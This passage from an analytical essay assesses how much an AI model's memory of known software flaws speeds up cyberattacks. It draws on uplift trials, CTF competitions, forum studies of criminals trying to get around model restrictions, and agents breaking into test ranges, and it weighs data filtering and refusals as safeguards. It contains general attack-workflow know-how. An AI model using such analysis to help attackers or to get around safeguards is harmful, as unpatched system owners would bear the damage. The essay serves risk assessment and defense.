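The limit applies only if the attacker would have succeeded anyway. Recall can also help a novice succeed who would otherwise have given up, and a percentage of time saved doesn't measure that. The limit also covers only the time saved by recalling the name of the flaw. A model that remembers a working exploit saves the time needed to write one too, although an attacker with Metasploit may already have the same exploit.

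### One server

The times in this table are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| Baseline | Naming the flaw | Whole attack | Most that recall can save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice with a search engine | 60 minutes | 20 hours | 5% |
| Expert with a scanner | 3 minutes | 5 hours | 1% |
| Agent with a database | 10 seconds | 50 minutes | 0.3% |

Mistakes reduce these savings and can cancel them. Suppose the expert's model misidentifies the flaw 10 percentage points more often than the scanner does, and each mistake wastes 40 minutes. The extra mistakes take an average of 4 minutes, so the expert would finish a minute sooner with the scanner. If the novice's model is wrong 20 percentage points more often than a web search, and each mistake wastes two hours, the average loss is 24 minutes, and the novice still saves 36 minutes.

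### Five thousand servers

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attacker has a list of 5,000 servers running 40 different combinations of product and version. Scanning the servers takes 5 hours. Looking up each combination by hand takes 15 minutes, or 10 hours in all. The attacker then spends 30 hours getting exploits to work for ten of the combinations and 5 hours running those exploits.

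Naming the flaws takes 10 of these 50 hours, so f is 20% and perfect recall would make the campaign 1.25 times as fast. But a short script could look up all 40 combinations in a database in about a minute, in which case recall would save only that minute.

The time spent naming flaws would increase with the number of different products attacked, but not with the number of servers running the same software. An attacker has to name a flaw only once if they start with it and search the internet for servers that have it, as the agent that attacked Langflow did.

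Agents may repeat the database lookup for every server, but they can work in parallel. If recall saves 10 seconds per server, the total for 5,000 servers is about 14 hours of machine time. Split evenly among 100 agents, that is just over 8 minutes each.

### Where the two sides disagree

Scanners already match software to known flaws, which is a reason to expect little uplift from a model's recall, but a novice may not have a scanner, know when to use one or be able to interpret its output. In one exchange that Wan and colleagues print, a participant asked Llama 3 405B what vulnerabilities an HP JetDirect printer has and, in the same message, what port 161 is, which a vulnerability database would have done little to explain.

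The model took 37 seconds to reply. The printed part of its answer suggests default passwords and easily guessed access strings, which are general weaknesses rather than CVEs. So the participant got an explanation and some plausible things to try, but the model recalled little from the CVE catalogue.

A novice can also use somebody else's tool instead of learning about flaws. CoinGeek's *AI tools used for spam, not cybercrime* describes a study by Hughes, Collier and Thomas of 97,895 threads from cybercrime forums, all posted since ChatGPT's release. Low-skilled users tended to rely on ready-made scripts because those worked. The researchers found very little discussion of whether AI tools were useful. Forum posts are an imperfect guide because people with a working method may keep quiet. The study also came out in March, before the newest agents.

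Another objection is that a model's memory is out of date and often wrong. The usual reply is that an attacker needs only one flaw that works, and an agent can try several. The agent can also check a recalled candidate against the official record in seconds. That would avoid many of the mistakes, but the attacker would be using lookup again, and recall would only have provided a good starting point for the search.

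Naming the flaw also may not be the difficult part. On the Apache challenge, agents usually named the right CVE and then failed to reach the flag. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, examined 200 failed attempts by five agents and found the following causes:

- 58% came from poor planning or losing track of earlier findings.
- 26% came from missing tools or commands with the wrong syntax.
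- 16% came from misreading a tool's output or lacking some piece of knowledge.

Better recall of flaws could have directly fixed at most the last 16% of failures, and probably much less, because that category also includes misread output and missing knowledge of other kinds. The proportions depend on the task. Better tools and documentation could fix 68% of failures on web challenges that usually took one to three steps. On a Windows network where the agent had to chain five to ten steps, 79% of failures were planning failures that better tools didn't fix.

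This objection is weaker for models that can also write the exploit, but most of the uplift then comes from their skill at building attacks, and it would remain if they looked up the flaw's name instead of recalling it. Anthropic also analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity and concluded that attackers were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations, whereas naming a flaw is normally an early step.

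Open-weight models strengthen the case for large uplift, because anyone who downloads one keeps its knowledge permanently. The model works offline, and no company can see the prompts or cut off access. These models can also write exploits. In an Anthropic comparison cited by Lbath and colleagues, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 produced complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview.

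An attacker who needs only the names of flaws, however, can get them from an offline database. Kali already comes with an archive of exploits, and a compressed copy of the CVE catalogue would probably take up less space than any model good enough to use it. Recall could help an agent inside a network with no internet connection, but the agent could bring a database too. A model's ability to write and repair exploits offline is much harder to replace.

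### People attacking with and without a model

Wan and colleagues used a sensible baseline, a person with a search engine. Half of their 62 volunteers were offensive-security experts, and the rest had technical backgrounds but didn't specialize in security. Each had an hour to attack a practice machine without a language model, then an hour to attack a different machine of similar difficulty with Llama 3 405B.

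With the model, novices completed 22% more phases and took about nine minutes less per phase. Experts completed 6% fewer phases and saved less than two minutes per phase. None of these differences was statistically significant, and no novice finished either attack.

Everyone worked without the model first, so some of the novices' improvement may have come from practice. But some volunteers had less time in the second hour because they had meetings, which may have reduced their improvement. One experienced participant said the model was good at suggesting next steps but "performed poorly in identifying specific exploits to attempt". This is close to a complaint about recall, but the model was from 2024.

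The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned a better-designed trial from the research organisation RAND, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 157 people to work with or without AI between September 2025 and January 2026. The models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants attempted three complete attacks of increasing difficulty.

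Most of the estimated gains in completing an attack weren't statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among people with technical backgrounds. Novices who finished an attack did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but these differences weren't significant either.

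A trial of this size can easily miss a useful gain. If half of the participants were novices, there were about 39 in each group, and the 95% interval for the 18-point difference could run from about −4 to +40 points, which is compatible with no benefit or a very large one.

For novices, the gains were largest on the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think AI gave people some basic skills, or enough encouragement to continue. This fits the argument that a novice doesn't need to know what to ask. Identifying a flaw is often an early step, so recall may have contributed to these gains, but help with ordinary commands may have contributed too.

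RAND's later test makes the results look dated. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, while the human participants had had up to eight hours. The researchers used simple prompts with no real security knowledge and intervened a little when a process got stuck.

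Sperisen and colleagues conclude that it is reasonable to assume novices can exploit many unpatched systems, or will be able to very soon. They didn't repeat the trial with novices, who might choose bad targets or fail to notice that the agent had stalled. Still, access to such an agent probably makes more difference than access to a 2025 chatbot. It is unclear how much of that difference comes from recall, because the agent can also plan, run tools and fix its own mistakes.

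Competitions provide larger but less controlled comparisons. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) describes a 72-hour event with 958 human-only teams and 120 AI-agent teams under human oversight. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the others. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times as high overall, but only 1.69 times as high among the top 5%. AI teams were slightly slower on average, but the best were several times faster than the best human teams.

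Those teams weren't randomly assigned, so the people who entered with agents may have been more skilled or more determined. The categories also included blockchain, secure coding and reverse engineering, where remembering a CVE is unlikely to help much. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, also reports that AI-assisted teams worked faster but that the top human team solved more challenges.

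*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) compares one novice using an AI agent with past contestants. The novice, who was also the researcher, solved four of five challenges. She had a background in systems engineering, so she was not a typical beginner, and results from one person can't establish an average gain.

A trial of recall would need at least three groups: people with a search engine, people with a model that can't search, and people with a model that can. The task should include both famous and obscure flaws. If the two groups with models did equally well on the famous flaws, search would be adding little for those flaws. Any difference between the group with only a search engine and the group whose model can't search could still come from the model's explanations and coding help as well as its recall. To separate these effects, researchers could tell some participants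 the name of the flaw at the start and see how much of the model's advantage disappeared.

### Whether attackers use the flaws that models remember

There is probably a lot of overlap between the flaws that models remember best and those that attackers use most, because people write most about exploited flaws. But nobody appears to have measured this overlap. Researchers could test models on CISA's list of exploited flaws and on a matched sample of unexploited ones, then weight the results by how many attacks use each flaw.

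Attackers do ask models about vulnerabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, and their examples include research into publicly reported vulnerabilities and "specific CVEs". But someone who asks about a specific CVE already has its name, so the model isn't saving them the work of matching a target's software to a known vulnerability.

Verizon's 2026 security report, based partly on data from Anthropic, found that attackers mostly used AI for familiar methods. According to TechTarget, less than 2.5% of AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques. SecurityWeek quotes a finding that when attackers developed malware and tools with AI, typically 55 known pieces of malware already did the same thing.

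These figures suggest that attackers ask for help in areas where models have plenty of training data. They don't show which flaws attackers exploit, because a "technique" in this classification can be as broad as exploiting any public-facing application. Attacks using a flaw from last week and the Struts flaw from 2017 would count as the same technique.

Scanners and Metasploit also cover familiar flaws best, so recall is most reliable where the attacker has good alternatives. An obscure flaw with a thin database record is harder to look up, but the model is also less likely to remember it. Recall would help most with a flaw that people have discussed widely but that databases haven't properly linked to the affected product. Such flaws may exist, since the NVD no longer adds details such as affected products to every record, but nobody has counted them.

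The most urgent flaws are too new for a model to remember. Lbath and colleagues looked at flaws that CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of their CVE record. In every year from 2022 to 2026, the median delay between record and listing was two to five days, and CISA listed 24% to 30% of the flaws on or before the day of the record. Developers take months to train and release a model, so an attacker who wants to use one of these flaws in its first week has to read about it.

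Recall becomes useful some time after the advisory is published, when fewer machines are vulnerable. Lbath and colleagues cite earlier research showing that patches for companies' client software can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines. If a program has 20,000 installations and 10% are still unpatched when a model that can recall the flaw is released, 2,000 targets remain. That may be enough for a criminal, but attackers who read the advisory on the first day had nearly ten times as many.

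The time from disclosure to attack hasn't become noticeably shorter since 2022, but this is little evidence about the effect of recall, which can't help with newly disclosed flaws. If recall were enabling many more people to attack, attacks on old flaws should increase. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat-intelligence group, told Hindustan Times that attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", with greater speed and scale. That is consistent with such an increase, but "known" includes flaws disclosed the previous week, and other kinds of automation could explain the greater scale.

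### Filtering training data and refusing requests

A developer could try to prevent recall by removing vulnerability records from a model's training data. If attackers can still look up the vulnerabilities, they would lose at most the advantage that recall had over lookup. In the invented single-server example, this would delay the novice by up to an hour, the expert by three minutes and the agent by ten seconds.

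A filtered model could still understand a record if given one, as most models did in the true-or-false tests by Bhusal and colleagues. Thorough filtering would also be difficult, because people discuss famous flaws in news stories, release notes and forum posts as well as in databases.

A user could restore some of the knowledge to an open-weight model by training it on vulnerability records, as Ovadia and colleagues did with their own models. But an attacker with the hardware for this would probably find it easier to connect the model to a database.

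Removing exploit code from training data might achieve more than removing the names of flaws, because it would affect the harder step. A weak model that can only reproduce a published Struts exploit would lose that ability, but its user could still download the exploit, and a stronger model could write one from the patch or description. Defenders would also lose a tool for checking whether their own servers are vulnerable. Before assuming that removal is worthwhile, I would want to see an experiment that trains two otherwise identical models, one with exploit code and one without, gives both web access and compares their attacks.

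Refusing to name a flaw also does little to hinder an attacker. An administrator deciding whether to update a server asks almost exactly the same question as an attacker, and both can type it into a search engine. Refusing to write an exploit or carry out the attack hinders attackers much more, especially those who can't do these things alone.

In the RAND trial, half of the participants with AI were refused at least once, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-up messages. This slowed them down. The later run with Claude Code still solved every challenge, so refusals can't have been a lasting obstacle. Developers have since added stronger safeguards to some models. For example, Google told Hindustan Times that Gemini 4 Carbon has several layers of protection designed to block requests for working exploits.

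Some evidence suggests that safeguards discourage ordinary criminals. The Croatian news site tportal's *Kibernetički kriminalci zasad imaju više problema nego koristi pri korištenju AI alata* appears to describe the same forum study as CoinGeek. Many posts were about getting around the restrictions on mainstream models, apparently without much success. Some users turned to older open models, which were less capable and often needed more computing power.

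That disadvantage may not last. Lbath and colleagues estimate that open-weight models reach the security-benchmark scores of closed models about eight months later. They rate the evidence for controlling access to models as weak, because companies have introduced identity checks but nobody has measured their effect on misuse, though the checks might still work. Even a delay of some months could be useful if organisations spent it installing patches. The delay would come from restricting the model's skill at carrying out attacks, since search engines would still supply the names.

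### Test networks built on famous flaws

A test network whose only way in is Log4Shell or the 2017 Struts flaw can make a model look better at breaking into servers than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model without lookup can name 95% of famous flaws and 10% of obscure ones, and can exploit half of the flaws it names. It will succeed on 47.5% of servers with famous flaws. If only one server in five has a famous flaw and the rest have obscure ones, its success rate falls to

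$$0.5\,(0.2\times0.95+0.8\times0.1)=13.5\%$$

If the model can look up every flaw, it succeeds on half of the servers in both cases. Using famous flaws therefore distorts a test of memory much more than a test of an agent with a database. But the difference could remain large even with lookup if the model also recalls exploits for the famous flaws and has to write new ones for the other flaws.

Researchers could measure this on the Equifax copy, where Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in two of five trials. They could replace Struts with an obscure framework that has an equally simple flaw, and leave the passwords, databases and network unchanged. A fall in the success rate would show how much the model had benefited from Struts being well known.

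Famous flaws are a poor sample of the CVE catalogue, but a test network full of them could be a fair guide to criminal use if criminals mostly attack servers with well-known flaws. It would still overstate the danger to a company that installs its updates.

Keeping a test challenge private prevents a model from learning its solution in advance, but if the challenge includes software with a public CVE, the model can still remember the flaw. Rodriguez and colleagues used 50 unpublished challenges to rule out learned solutions. Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, solved 11 of them, and its success rate on those testing vulnerability exploitation was about 6%.

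The strongest current models don't seem to need a planted, well-known flaw to break into a network. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI had hardened, with no planted route for an attacker. This is good evidence that models don't succeed on test networks only because the designers chose memorable flaws. The models may still have remembered a published flaw, because ordinary software can contain some that nobody planted.

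Sperisen and colleagues are more concerned that most test networks have nobody defending them. They want future tests to include people or systems that can detect and respond to an attack. Recall might look less useful in such a test, because an agent that tries several half-remembered flaws would give the defenders several chances to notice it.
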